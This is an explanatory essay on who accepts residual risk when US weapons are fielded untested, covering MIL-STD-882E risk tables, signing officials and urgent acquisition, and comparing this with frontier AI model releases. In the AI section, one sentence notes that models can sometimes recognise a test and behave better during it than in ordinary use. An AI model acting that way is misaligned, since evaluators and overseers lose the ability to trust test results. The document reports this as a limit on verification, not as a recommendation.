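# Who accepts the remaining risk when weapons are fielded untested and when frontier AI models are released

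## What it means to accept a residual risk

Risk acceptance is an authorized person's recorded decision to go ahead with an activity despite a stated risk that safeguards have not removed. Armed forces make such decisions when they issue weapons to troops, sometimes before testing has finished. AI companies face a comparable decision when they release a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability), because nobody can fully verify how it will behave. Written procedures for weapon safety go back decades, while AI companies have written most of their own rules since 2023.

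### Hazard, safeguard and residual risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write product standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The blade of a table saw is a hazard. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Losing a finger is a severe harm, and its probability depends on how often hands come near the blade, how often something slips, and whether the carpenter can pull away in time.

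Safeguards lower one or both of these quantities. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks them by effectiveness. The best is to remove the hazard, which the workshop could do by buying its boards ready cut. The next best is to choose a saw with a smaller blade, followed by fitting a guard or a brake that stops the blade on contact with skin, and then adding a light that shows when the blade is still turning. Signs, training and protective equipment come last, and the Department advises against relying on them alone where the hazard could kill or maim. The 2012 standard is still current, as amended by the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

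Residual risk is what remains after all the planned safeguards are in place. For example, a saw's guard gets in the way of some narrow cuts, so a carpenter will eventually remove it. ISO/IEC count such predictable misuse as part of the risk. They also warn against the word "safe" because the public tends to take it as a promise of protection from every hazard. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for instance.

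ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under the military definition, there is no acceptable level of residual risk until an official sets one. This reflects a limit of measurement, though it may sound circular. Tests can estimate how often the saw's brake will fail, but somebody still has to decide whether the furniture is worth one lost finger in ten years.

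### Assessing, advising, accepting and bearing

That decision is one of four separate acts. An engineer assesses the risk by estimating how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. An inspector advises the owner to keep the saw or scrap it. The owner accepts the risk by deciding to keep the saw running, and the carpenter who uses it bears the risk. A hobbyist in a garage does all four, which is perhaps why people don't distinguish them in ordinary speech. In a large organisation different people do them, so "the safety team approved it" can mean that specialists estimated the risk, that they recommended what to do, or that somebody decided to accept it. This ambiguity can help everyone involved avoid blame after an accident.

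The risk management directive of NASA, the US space agency, draws an unusually careful distinction between accepting a risk and concurring with that decision. Project managers accept risks and are accountable for doing so. Specialists called technical authorities, who work independently of the project, then state whether they concur on three points: that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If a specialist does not concur, the decision moves up one level of management. A refusal therefore does not by itself stop a flight, but it changes who is accountable for going ahead. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency created these posts in response to a recommendation by the board that investigated the breakup of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 with seven astronauts aboard.

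The people who bear a risk rarely sign anything, so NASA and the Department of Defense require others to speak for them. At NASA, the official spokesperson for the astronauts or pilots and their chain of supervisors must formally consent on their behalf. At the Department of Defense, a user representative, who speaks for the troops, must concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative must also be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, which is sensible because a junior officer would find it hard to refuse a senior one. NASA's Administrator consents for the general public. This consent is weak because the Administrator also wants the mission to fly, but it can at least be traced to a specific office.

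An organisation can also accept a risk without calling it that. NASA treats cancelling a promised test, or deciding to move a project into its next phase, as accepting a risk, and it requires the same reasons and signatures as for any other risk acceptance. This rule matters a great deal for untested equipment, because whoever cancels a test accepts the risk of any problems it might have found.

### The seven elements of a complete acceptance

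A complete acceptance has seven elements. The NASA directive and the military standard provide a basis for the first six but very little for the seventh.

1. **A named person.** One individual signs, and a committee or a company does not count. NASA managers may delegate the work but stay accountable for the decision.
2. **A source of authority.** A law, a rule or a written delegation fixes how much risk this person may accept. In US weapon programs the required rank rises with the level of risk.
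3. **A written statement of the risk.** It covers who could come to harm, how, how badly and how probably. For the saw it might read: given that carpenters remove the guard for narrow cuts, a hand may reach the blade and lose fingers, perhaps once in ten years.
4. **The evidence seen.** The record lists the tests and analyses that the signer had, and those that were missing. The Department of Defense has the government keep the supporting documents for the life of the system, so that an investigator can reconstruct the decision years later.
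5. **The agreement of those exposed, or of their representative.** Silence does not count, and neither does ignorance of the risk.
6. **Conditions with an end date.** The acceptance covers a particular version, use and group of users, and it lapses unless somebody renews it. The military standard ties each assessment to a specified configuration of hardware and software during a specified event, so one weapon may need several acceptances. NASA sets an interval for reviewing the assumptions. An end date is stricter than either rule, because under it inaction stops the activity.
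7. **Consequences for the signer.** Something happens to a person who accepts a risk carelessly or without authority, whether in career, discipline or law. NASA's rules on acceptance call the manager accountable but name no penalty, and the military standard's clause on acceptance does not name one either.

These elements measure whether outsiders can trace and examine a decision, not whether the decision was wise. Documentation can be complete for a reckless decision and missing for a sound one.

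Another fair objection is that paperwork crowds out judgment. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, complains that US Army programs spent significant resources drafting and routing memoranda that did not always lead to measurable improvements. NASA partly agrees, stating in its directive that it does not want to force a formal process on every minor risk. But for most decisions, all seven elements would fit on a page or two. Most of the work is in gathering the evidence, which a responsible signer would want anyway.

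### How a weapon reaches troops

A US weapon program normally begins when a military service identifies a need. A program manager, the official who runs the program, oversees the contractor that designs the weapon. Engineers run developmental tests to check whether the design meets its specification, and troops then use the weapon in operational tests under conditions as close to combat as practical. Production follows, then fielding, which means placing the weapon into operational use with units. Before fielding, the US Army makes a further decision called materiel release, which confirms that the equipment is safe, suitable for its purpose and supportable with parts and maintenance.

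Risk acceptance starts long before this last gate. The Department of Defense requires it before any people, equipment or surroundings are exposed to a known hazard, including the crew at the first test firing. If accidents in the field later reveal a new hazard, or show that a known one is worse than engineers thought, the proper authority must accept the revised risk.

The department that runs this system now goes by two names. *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), a White House executive order of September 2025, allows "Department of War" as a secondary title but leaves the statutory name in control until the law changes. The compromise defence bill for 2026 did not adopt the new name (The Fiscal Times, *Defense Spending Tops $900 Billion in Compromise 2026 NDAA*, 2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a bill that does (Freking, *House votes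 to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, 2026), and a Senate committee advanced similar wording. The change was still not law on October 26, 2026, when the department's chief spokesman was urging Congress to keep it in the final bill (EconoTimes, *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*). In recent documents, "Department of War" and "Secretary of War" refer to the same body and the same official as before.

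A commander may want a weapon before all these steps are complete. An enemy can field a new drone or roadside bomb within weeks, while a test program takes months or years. If troops are dying now, a jammer that works most of the time may save more of them than a better one that arrives next year. The commander is weighing the risk of using an unproven weapon against the risk of waiting, and both fall largely on the same soldiers.

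Testing accounts for only part of the wait, however. McCallum, who leads materiel release policy for the Army, describes a six-month pilot involving 26 programs. The participating group tailored its release requirements to its equipment, and the Army compared the results with those of a control group. One drone program reached soldiers more than eight months sooner. In July 2026 the Army announced that it was extending the approach to all programs and giving the release decision to portfolio acquisition executives, new officials who oversee groups of related programs. McCallum concludes that the pilot saved time and preserved safety, but the article contains no figures on defects or injuries, so the time savings are better documented than the safety results.

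### How a frontier model reaches the public

A company first trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts text well. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. Evaluation overlaps with training. Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and try to make it misbehave. Most leading companies compare the results with their safety framework, a set of published rules on severe risks.

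A company may start using a model internally before it has finished evaluating it. Employees use the model to write code or run experiments, sometimes with access to the company's own systems, so some exposure to risk comes before release, as it does for a weapon's test crew. Release can be gradual, from a few trusted customers to everyone with an account. A company that hosts its own model can restrict or withdraw it later, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them for download.

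No present test can verify a model's behaviour in all uses, partly because passing every test does not rule out rare failures. If a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is therefore the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A million clean tests are thus compatible with three dangerous failures per million conversations, which would be 300 a day for a model that handles a hundred million conversations daily.

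Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Real users include people who try hard to bypass the safeguards, and businesses that connect the model to tools its testers never saw. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Engineers cannot solve these problems by inspecting the design, because training produces the behaviour and nobody can yet read it reliably from the weights.

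Safety engineers in older fields have faced milder versions of this problem. The Department of Defense specifies how thoroughly weapons software must be analyzed and checked to give sufficient confidence in each safety function. Because the probability of attempted sabotage or hacking is hard to estimate, NASA recommends assuming that the attacker is present and asking how likely harm would then be. Both methods partly apply to AI models. They give the person who signs off on the risk a better account of what remains unknown, but they don't prove that the model is safe.

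### Where weapons and models differ

Weapons and AI models differ most in how people are exposed to the remaining risk. Soldiers usually cannot decline the equipment they are given, but they are trained on it, and someone of rank has a duty to speak for them. No one in the procedure has that duty toward civilians near the fighting. Users of an AI model can stop using it and have agreed to terms of service, though few of them could describe the risks. A hospital hit by a cyberattack carried out with a model's help may never have used the model or agreed to anything. An AI model can also expose far more people, since a flaw in a popular model reaches all of its users on the same day.

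Delay in fielding a weapon can get soldiers killed by the enemy, whereas a company that delays a model mainly loses customers and revenue to competitors. Companies also argue that if they wait, a less careful developer will take the lead. That argument may have some merit, but every company can make it about every other, and each release puts more pressure on the others to release. It also doesn't establish that a particular residual risk is worth taking.

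Delaying the release of an AI model also has drawbacks. If a company holds back a capable model for three months, people cannot use it to find and repair software flaws or to help with medical research. These benefits are spread thinly over many people, whereas the company that decides on the release collects the revenue directly. A commander who asks for an untested weapon also has a stake in the decision, but that stake is mostly the lives of the troops who will carry it.

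## Working out who must sign for a weapon

For a US weapon, the level of residual risk determines who may accept that risk. The method is set out in MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard. Engineers list the hazards, rate each one for severity and probability, look up the resulting risk level in a table, and take the risk to the official with authority over that level. The lookup is mechanical, so almost all the judgment goes into the ratings. A small change in a rating can change which official makes the decision.

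In an imaginary program to buy 2,000 drones, a small motor moves each drone's tail fin. If the motor jams just after launch, the drone can swing back and kill one of the people who launched it.

### From hazard to risk level

The engineers first look for hazards in the hardware, the software and the way people will use the drone, from its first test to its disposal. They draw on accident data and lessons from similar systems. They record each hazard in a tracking system that the contractor and the government share, along with its ratings, its safeguards, the evidence that the safeguards work, and every later acceptance of its risk.

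Every later step depends on this list of known hazards, because officials don't have to accept the risk of a hazard that isn't on it. A program that searches carelessly for hazards will therefore have fewer risks to sign for.

Next comes severity, which the Department divides into four categories:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
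| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

Environmental damage has a scale of its own. Any one kind of harm is enough to place a hazard in a category, so the crash of an empty $10 million aircraft gets the same rating as a death. The top category has no upper limit, so a fault that could kill one member of a launch crew is rated the same as one that could sink a ship with everyone aboard.

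For probability there are two verbal scales, one for a single item and one for the whole fleet, and an appendix adds numbers:

| Probability | In the life of one item | Across the fleet | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
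| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | Unlikely enough to assume it may never happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |

A further level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists. No amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard to this level. The numbers in the appendix are guidance, and each program must write down the ones it uses. A program without representative data uses the verbal descriptions instead.

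Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The jammed motor could kill, so its severity is Catastrophic. Suppose the engineers estimate a 5 in 10,000 chance that it will hurt or kill somebody over each drone's life. That probability is Remote, which makes the risk Serious. Across the fleet of 2,000 drones, the expected number of such accidents is 2,000 × 0.0005 = 1. If the drones fail independently, whoever accepts the risk is accepting a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2,000, or about 63 per cent, of at least one such accident.

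The Remote level covers a thousandfold range, so a fault with a probability of 2 in a million per drone would also be Serious, although this fleet would almost certainly never experience it. If the army bought 20,000 drones, it could expect ten accidents. The probability for each drone would still be Remote, but ten accidents would fit the fleet description of Occasional, "will happen several times", which would make the risk High. The Department advises programs to define fleet size but gives no rule for choosing between the per-drone and fleet descriptions.

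The unit of exposure matters even more. Under the appendix, a program may count accidents per item, per flight hour, per missile firing or per year of service. If each drone flies 1,000 hours, then 5 in 10,000 per lifetime is 5 in 10 million per flight hour. Changing the unit alone moves the probability to Improbable and the risk to Medium, so a lower official can sign for the same drone. The safety rules of one Air Force test center, Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), treat a hazard probability as meaningless without a period of exposure. An official asked to sign should probably check that period before considering the probability.

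Engineers also rate hazards one at a time. If each drone has thirty independent faults, each with a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, its chance of a fatal accident is about 1.5 per cent. A single hazard with that probability would be rated High, but the tracking system lists thirty separate hazards rated Serious, and no mandatory step adds their risks together.

### The officials who accept

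The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defence systems, sets out who must sign for each level of risk. The component acquisition executive (the top acquisition official of a military service) or the Defense Acquisition Executive (the equivalent for the whole department) accepts high risks. An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts serious risks. The program manager accepts medium and low risks. In a joint program, the officials of the lead service sign.

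The lead systems engineer, the program's chief engineer, must document that the right official has accepted each risk before anyone is exposed to it. Fielding decisions must address the status of every serious and high risk, so the official who decides on fielding can ask about them.

This arrangement takes the gravest decisions away from the program manager, who answers for cost, schedule and performance and is under the most pressure to deliver. That pressure also gives the manager a reason to hope that a risk will be rated Medium. But the lead systems engineer, who analyzes the hazards, works for the program manager. The instruction therefore prevents the manager from accepting serious risks, but it doesn't make the ratings that determine which risks are serious independent of the manager.

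Letting offices outside a program see its accepted risks helps somewhat. Under the Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a safety rule for its Life Cycle Management Center, the center's safety office keeps a database of the risks that senior officials have accepted, and higher safety offices can consult it. But the database contains high and serious risks, so a fatal hazard that a program has underrated as Medium may never appear in it.

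The services may also replace the standard tables with versions derived from them, if they formally approve the changes. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex has relabelled Serious hazards as Medium and lets the head of a group or division accept them. Its commander accepts High risks without consulting anyone outside the center, and two higher safety offices learn of the decision within five working days. For software, the center instead treats Serious risks as High. These rules cover a test center's own systems and don't show how the services treat weapons bound for troops. But a signed form needs to identify the table used, because "medium" can mean two different things within one service.

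### The rules in force in late 2026

The Arnold complex's rules dated 1 May 2026 still cite the 2023 amendment of 882E, but 882E may be replaced. DeLuca reported in a 2024 briefing that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, if the reviewers recommended one and obtained approval.

The list of signers is now in DoDI 5000.88. The 2012 text refers to DoDI 5000.02 instead, so anyone who reads only that text will look in the wrong place. In 2023 the Air Force broadened the reference to the whole 5000 series of instructions. The Department of War's official register, *DoW Issuances*, with entries up to 28 August 2026, shows no changes to DoDI 5000.88 since it was issued in November 2020.

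In November 2025 the department announced that it would turn program executive officers, who are in the middle of the list, into portfolio acquisition executives with more freedom to move money and trade requirements for speed. Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, described the aim as a shift "from a culture of compliance to one of calculated risk-taking" (Army Times, *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp*, 2025). The Air Force converted its first five posts in January 2026 and had designated executives for all 17 portfolios by 4 July. The Space Force settled on nine executives in a memorandum of 22 June, according to GovConWire's *Space Force Overhauls Capability Procurement Structure With 9 Mission-Focused Portfolio Acquisition Executives* (2026).

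Where this change has taken effect, the portfolio acquisition executive almost certainly signs for serious risks. DoDI 5000.88 assigns those risks to the program executive officer "level", so the exact title does not matter. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonymous in the Air Force's acquisition process model until policy is updated. The new post is also at the same level as the old one, since under the federal statute reproduced in Congress.wiki's *10 U.S.C. 1732*, the service's acquisition executive designates the portfolio acquisition executive, and program managers normally report directly to that person.

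This is still an inference, because none of these three texts names the new executives as the officials who accept safety risks. A one-line amendment to DoDI 5000.88 would settle the question. Until then, a careful program would get the delegation in writing. At the Life Cycle Management Center, staff who are unsure which official should decide can ask a safety manager, who gets an answer from higher headquarters.

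The change makes responsibility easier to trace in one respect, since the Air Force has published the name of each portfolio's executive. It also concentrates power, because in the Army portfolio executives now also make the materiel release decision. One person may therefore set a program's pace, accept its serious hazards and release the weapon to troops.

### The users' veto and the safety boards

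The main check on that person is that the user representative must concur in high and serious risks. Forbes (2015), in an Air Force briefing, explained that this lets operators and maintainers prevent the acceptance of a risk they find unacceptable. They have this power because they, unlike the acquisition officials, will be exposed to the risk. This check is stronger than NASA's arrangement, where a specialist's refusal sends the decision up one level.

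For fielding, the representative is a command or agency that the department has formally designated to speak for the users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. If the drone's first launch is at a test range, the range crew's command must therefore concur, even if a different command will eventually receive the drones.

The veto does not cover medium risks, which include hazards that could kill but whose probability the engineers rate as Improbable. The drone program could therefore avoid needing the users' agreement by counting per flight hour. The veto is also limited to hazards that come from the system itself. As Forbes noted, operational commanders can accept operational risks without consulting the acquisition side. For example, no acquisition official has to sign for the risk when a commander launches the drones in a storm.

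Safety review boards outside the program examine a weapon's hazards. The Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a fire aboard the aircraft carrier Forrestal killed 134 sailors in 1967. The board's specialists review weapons that contain explosives and the systems that control those weapons. The Air Force has a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board, and the Army has a board that reviews fuzes, the devices that set off a munition. The Department of War lists a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.69 of August 2023, on joint safety reviews for weapons that several services share.

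None of these boards is among the officials whom the Department of Defense authorizes to accept risk. A major program must list the outside safety reviews, approvals and certifications it needs and also obtain its risk acceptances. A board can therefore delay a weapon by withholding an approval the program needs, which gives its advice considerable force. But an official who signs after a favourable review has still accepted the risk personally and cannot pass that responsibility to the board.

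### Before anyone is exposed

The rule that officials must accept a risk before exposure to it dates from 7 March 2007, according to a briefing hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association. The previous edition of the standard used the term "residual mishap risk" for the risk left after engineers had applied or exhausted every safeguard. An official who waited until then to sign would do so near the end of development, when test crews might already have worked beside the hazard for years.

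The current edition replaces that single figure with several. Initial risk is the first assessment, which stays on record as a baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. Event risk is the level for one configuration during one event, and this is the level an official accepts beforehand. In practice, it is the residual risk given the safeguards in place that day.

NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), another briefing, covers risk acceptance for tests, demonstrations, fielding and the period after fielding. In the drone's first flights, the crew could launch it from behind a concrete wall, which makes a death much less likely. In a later trial, soldiers might stand beside the launcher as they would in combat. The earlier signature would not apply to that trial because the soldiers would have no wall to protect them, even though the motor would be the same.

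A change of design has the same effect. A new supplier's motor may jam more often, and a software update may alter how the drone responds to a jam. If an old acceptance carried over automatically, the official would become responsible for a machine that nobody had described to them. The standard sets no general expiry date for an acceptance, but local rules can require periodic reviews. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex reviews its High risks every year and those the standard calls Serious every two years, even if nothing has changed.

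### When software makes the decision

A motor wears out at a rate that engineers can measure on a test bench. A programming error is present from the first flight and does nothing until a particular set of circumstances triggers it. The Department of Defense therefore considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has, and the result determines how thoroughly they must check it. For an accident that could kill, the rules work as follows:

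| The software's control | Required checks | Risk level if the checks are unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts, and nobody can reliably step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests | High |
| Semi-autonomous: it acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or its display calls for immediate human action | The same | High |
| Redundant and fault-tolerant: its commands need completion by someone or something else, with independent backups | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety tests | Serious |
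| Influential: it informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests | Medium |
| No safety impact | None | None |

Suppose the drone's software steers it away from the launch crew with no time for anyone to intervene, and the program runs out of time before analyzing the code. The program manager must then document a decision either to pay for the missing analysis or to prepare a formal assessment so that somebody can accept a high risk. The manager cannot accept that risk. That decision goes to the component acquisition executive, and the users must concur.

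This is the best rule in the standard, because it turns missing evidence into a risk that someone has to own. Nobody needs to show that the code contains an error. The program has to show that it looked. (Reading code reveals far less about a trained neural network, one of several limits on using this table for AI models.)

The weak point is the choice of category. A display that warns the crew to take cover is semi-autonomous if the crew must act on the warning at once. If the program classifies the same display as influential, the engineers can skip the analysis of design and code. If they leave other checks unfinished, the resulting risk is only medium, and the program manager can accept it without the users' concurrence. An official reviewing the file should ask for the reasons behind the category as well as the test results.

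Completed checks may still find defects. Optional guidance in the standard rates a defect by the number of independent safeguards that remain between it and a fatal accident. With none left the risk is High, with one it is Serious, with two Medium and with three Low. A safeguard can be a human action or an interlock, a device that blocks an action until conditions are safe. Treating the two as equal seems to overrate human reliability. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and it limits how far reliance on people can lower a rating.

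### How much testing a low number needs

Hardware has no comparable rule that assigns a risk level when tests are missing. If the drone program has no data, its engineers can choose the verbal description "unlikely but possible" and rate the risk Serious without a single flight. The estimate of 5 in 10,000 may be sound, but the official who signs needs to know how much of it comes from testing.

The 3/*n* bound for test conversations with an AI model applies equally to *n* independent trials of a drone. For a fault that could kill, it produces these results:

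| Trials without an accident | Upper bound on the probability | Risk level at that bound | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Program or portfolio executive |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Program manager |

It therefore takes about 3,000 accident-free trials to support a rating of Serious instead of High, or about 4,700 trials if one ends in an accident. Each trial has to last a drone's whole life, because that is the period the estimate covers. Even if the army flew all 2,000 drones until they wore out and nobody came to harm, the upper bound would be 1.5 in 1,000, which is still High, so flight tests alone could never justify a Serious rating before fielding.

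The engineers can reduce the testing needed by splitting the problem. Suppose a jammed motor sends the drone into the crew in only one case in ten. The program then has to show that fewer than 1 motor in 100 jams during its life, and 300 motor lifetimes on a test bench without a jam would be enough. This method is legitimate, and records from similar motors can strengthen the result. But the conclusion now depends on the one-in-ten figure and on the bench reproducing the shock and vibration of a real launch. If the true figure is one in two, the same tests support only a High rating.

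The standard does not require programs to use the upper bound, and a new motor with 100 clean trials may well be far safer than 3 in 100. But an official who accepts the motor as a Serious risk on that record is relying mostly on engineering judgment. Too little testing should send the decision to a higher-level official, as unfinished software checks do, but this will happen only if the engineers report the uncertainty. If someone enters a low number instead, the decision stays at a lower level, and the temptation to do that is strongest when a commander wants the weapon at once. The tracking system should therefore record who chose the number and why, next to the name of the official who accepted the risk.

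## Signing when the weapon is needed at once

Suppose a commander asks for the imaginary drone before anyone has tested its motor. Troops are under attack, and running 300 motors on a test bench until they wear out could take months. Under department-wide rules, an acquisition official accepts the drone's risk, even when the commander insists on having the drone untested. The Army also requires a signature from a general on the receiving side, so there the receiving side shares in accepting the risk.

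### From request to fielding

A commander's request becomes an urgent operational need when the military validates it as necessary to prevent deaths or mission failure. The Department of Defense's *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs* (2022), or Directive 5000.71, covers the request and its validation. The department's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019), or Instruction 5000.81, covers what happens after validation. The department's acquisition university, DAU, lists both as current rules in its *Policies & Guidance* (2026).

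Anyone may submit a request, according to DAU's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*. The first general, admiral or senior civilian in the chain of command who agrees that it is urgent certifies it and forwards it to the combatant command, the headquarters for a region or function. These officials then decide on it in turn:

| Official | Decision |
|---|---|
| Combatant commander | Whether to submit the request, and how it ranks against the command's other needs |
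| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer | Whether the need is valid, given the danger to the mission and to US forces if nobody meets it |
| Executive director of the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office for urgent needs | Which military service or agency must meet it |
| Component acquisition executive | Who will be the program manager and who will be the milestone decision authority |
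| Milestone decision authority | Which tests to run, which defects to fix, which risks to accept, and whether to produce and field the weapon |

The milestone decision authority is the official who lets a program move from one phase to the next. For an urgent need, this official consults the users and whoever validated the request, then determines, in the Department of Defense's words, "which deficiencies must be resolved and what risks can be accepted". Under Directive 5000.71, the combatant commander identifies, ranks and submits needs, and can later judge whether the equipment solved the problem, but has no duty to decide which risks to accept.

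The belief that commanders accept the risk still has a reasonable basis. The program manager must consider the danger to the requesting commander if no weapon arrives in time, and commanders control how their troops use the weapon. The department expects users to develop tactics that reduce the accepted risks. With the drone, the acquisition official would accept the chance that the motor jams, and the commander would decide whether the crew launches from behind a wall. The two decisions depend on each other, since the official may have accepted an unreliable motor only because the crew was expected to launch from behind a wall.

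Consulting the users is a weaker safeguard than obtaining their concurrence, which the ordinary system requires before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Instruction 5000.81 does not mention the risk levels in MIL-STD-882E, so it is unclear whether an urgent program still needs the users' concurrence and a higher official's signature. It probably does, because the department describes the urgent route as a tailored version of the ordinary one. But the department also lets officials waive regulations on this route, so a program manager could argue that neither is required.

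It can also be hard to establish who the milestone decision authority was. The department allows delegation to whatever level speeds up fielding. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025), which reprints the instruction with the Air Force's own additions, allows a program executive officer to hold the authority for smaller programs and pass it to "any authorized individual". The delegation must be in writing unless the service's acquisition executive waives this. If it is waived, an investigator might find a signature on the decision but no document showing that the signer had the authority to make it.

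### Missing tests and who hears about them

Congress set the conditions for urgent purchases in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*. Normally the military must be able to field the weapon within two years, using proven technology and without much further development. Because little development should remain, the department considers a full test plan generally unnecessary, and the milestone decision authority may ask for a short one instead. The program must still assess performance, safety and survivability, but it can field the weapon without fixing every safety defect it finds.

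In a combat emergency, officials can waive laws and regulations on testing. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must first determine in writing that troops urgently need the weapon to correct a deficiency that has caused combat casualties or is likely to cause them. The Secretary or Deputy then designates a senior official, who may grant the waiver after determining in writing that the laws and regulations would unnecessarily impede the purchase. Similar powers cover some other urgent needs, including cyberattacks. The waiver is the most drastic step on the urgent route and one of the easiest to trace, since it requires two written findings by identifiable people.

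Congress also limited the effect of a poor test result. Under the U.S. Code, the program must report any shortfall against the original request to the official who decides on deployment. The official can refuse a weapon because of a shortfall found in the operational assessment, but the department's procedures may not require that refusal. This makes sense when the alternative is to leave troops with nothing, and it makes the outcome depend heavily on one person's judgment.

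Users receive information about the known hazards and accepted accident risks with the weapon's technical data. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the department's independent test office, must agree before officials field any program the office oversees. If officials deploy a weapon before operational testing is complete, the Director has access to records from the field to finish the evaluation. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that left the office with fewer than 50 staff, which probably reduces the number of urgent programs it can examine closely.

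Congress receives a notice that identifies the weapon, its expected cost and the source of the money. The notice doesn't have to mention testing, but the Director may send test reports to the congressional defense committees.

These rules do not require anyone to give the troops a list of the tests nobody ran. The drone's crew would learn that the motor can jam because engineers already know about it. But if nobody had flown the drone in heavy rain, the list of known hazards might not mention rain, and the crew could easily assume that the drone was safe to fly in it.

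The department still requires the service to assess the weapon after deployment. Within a year of fielding it, the service must also appoint an official to recommend whether to scrap it, keep it for the current conflict or turn it into a regular program. The official must consider accident data. If the service keeps the weapon for the conflict, it must renew that decision at least every two years.

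### The Army's urgent materiel release

The Army must also make its own materiel release decision, and an urgent release lets it issue a weapon before the usual checks are complete. The U.S. Army's *Type Classification, Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2013) restricts urgent releases to a stated quantity, place and use, for troops who have deployed or are about to. Programs may not use urgent releases to make up for delays or to meet a budget deadline.

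An urgent release can go ahead without several documents that normally support a release, including the test command's full evaluation, the assessment of training and the certificates for maintenance and spare parts. Certification that the equipment works with other Army systems can follow within a year. The U.S. Army's *Instructions for Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2010) still requires four main documents:

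1. A validated request or an order from Army headquarters.
2. A safety and health assessment from a safety office of the Army Materiel Command, the Army's main logistics organisation, with input from the Army Test and Evaluation Command.
3. A letter from the program manager that tells the receiving command about all known hazards, limitations and restrictions on use.
4. A statement in which a general officer, or a civilian of equivalent rank, accepts the weapon with its known safety risks.

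The test command issues its own statement as either a safety confirmation, for equipment that a unit will keep, or a safety release, for tests and experiments. An Army rule quoted on the command's page *Safety Verification* requires a safety release for tests, training and demonstrations involving soldiers. The command does not accept any risk by issuing either statement. Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, describes the safety release as a critical input to the unit commander's own risk assessment.

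The command has recently made these releases easier to obtain. Sumpter, the technical director of the center that writes them, reports that staff at the lowest level can now sign them, that some stay valid until the equipment changes, and that the command no longer requires them in some cases. A single group release covers small unarmed commercial drones on an approved list. The releases also now give each hazard's risk with and without safeguards, so a commander can see how much the risk rises if troops skip a precaution.

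The general's statement makes the belief about commanders partly right. The U.S. Army lets either the receiving command or the requester provide it, so the same general may ask for a weapon and accept its risk. That general need not be the combatant commander. The general accepts only known risks, so nobody has accepted a hazard that testing would have revealed. When a unit leaves the theatre, its replacement can inherit the weapon without a new release, and the soldiers using it may then serve under a general who never signed for it.

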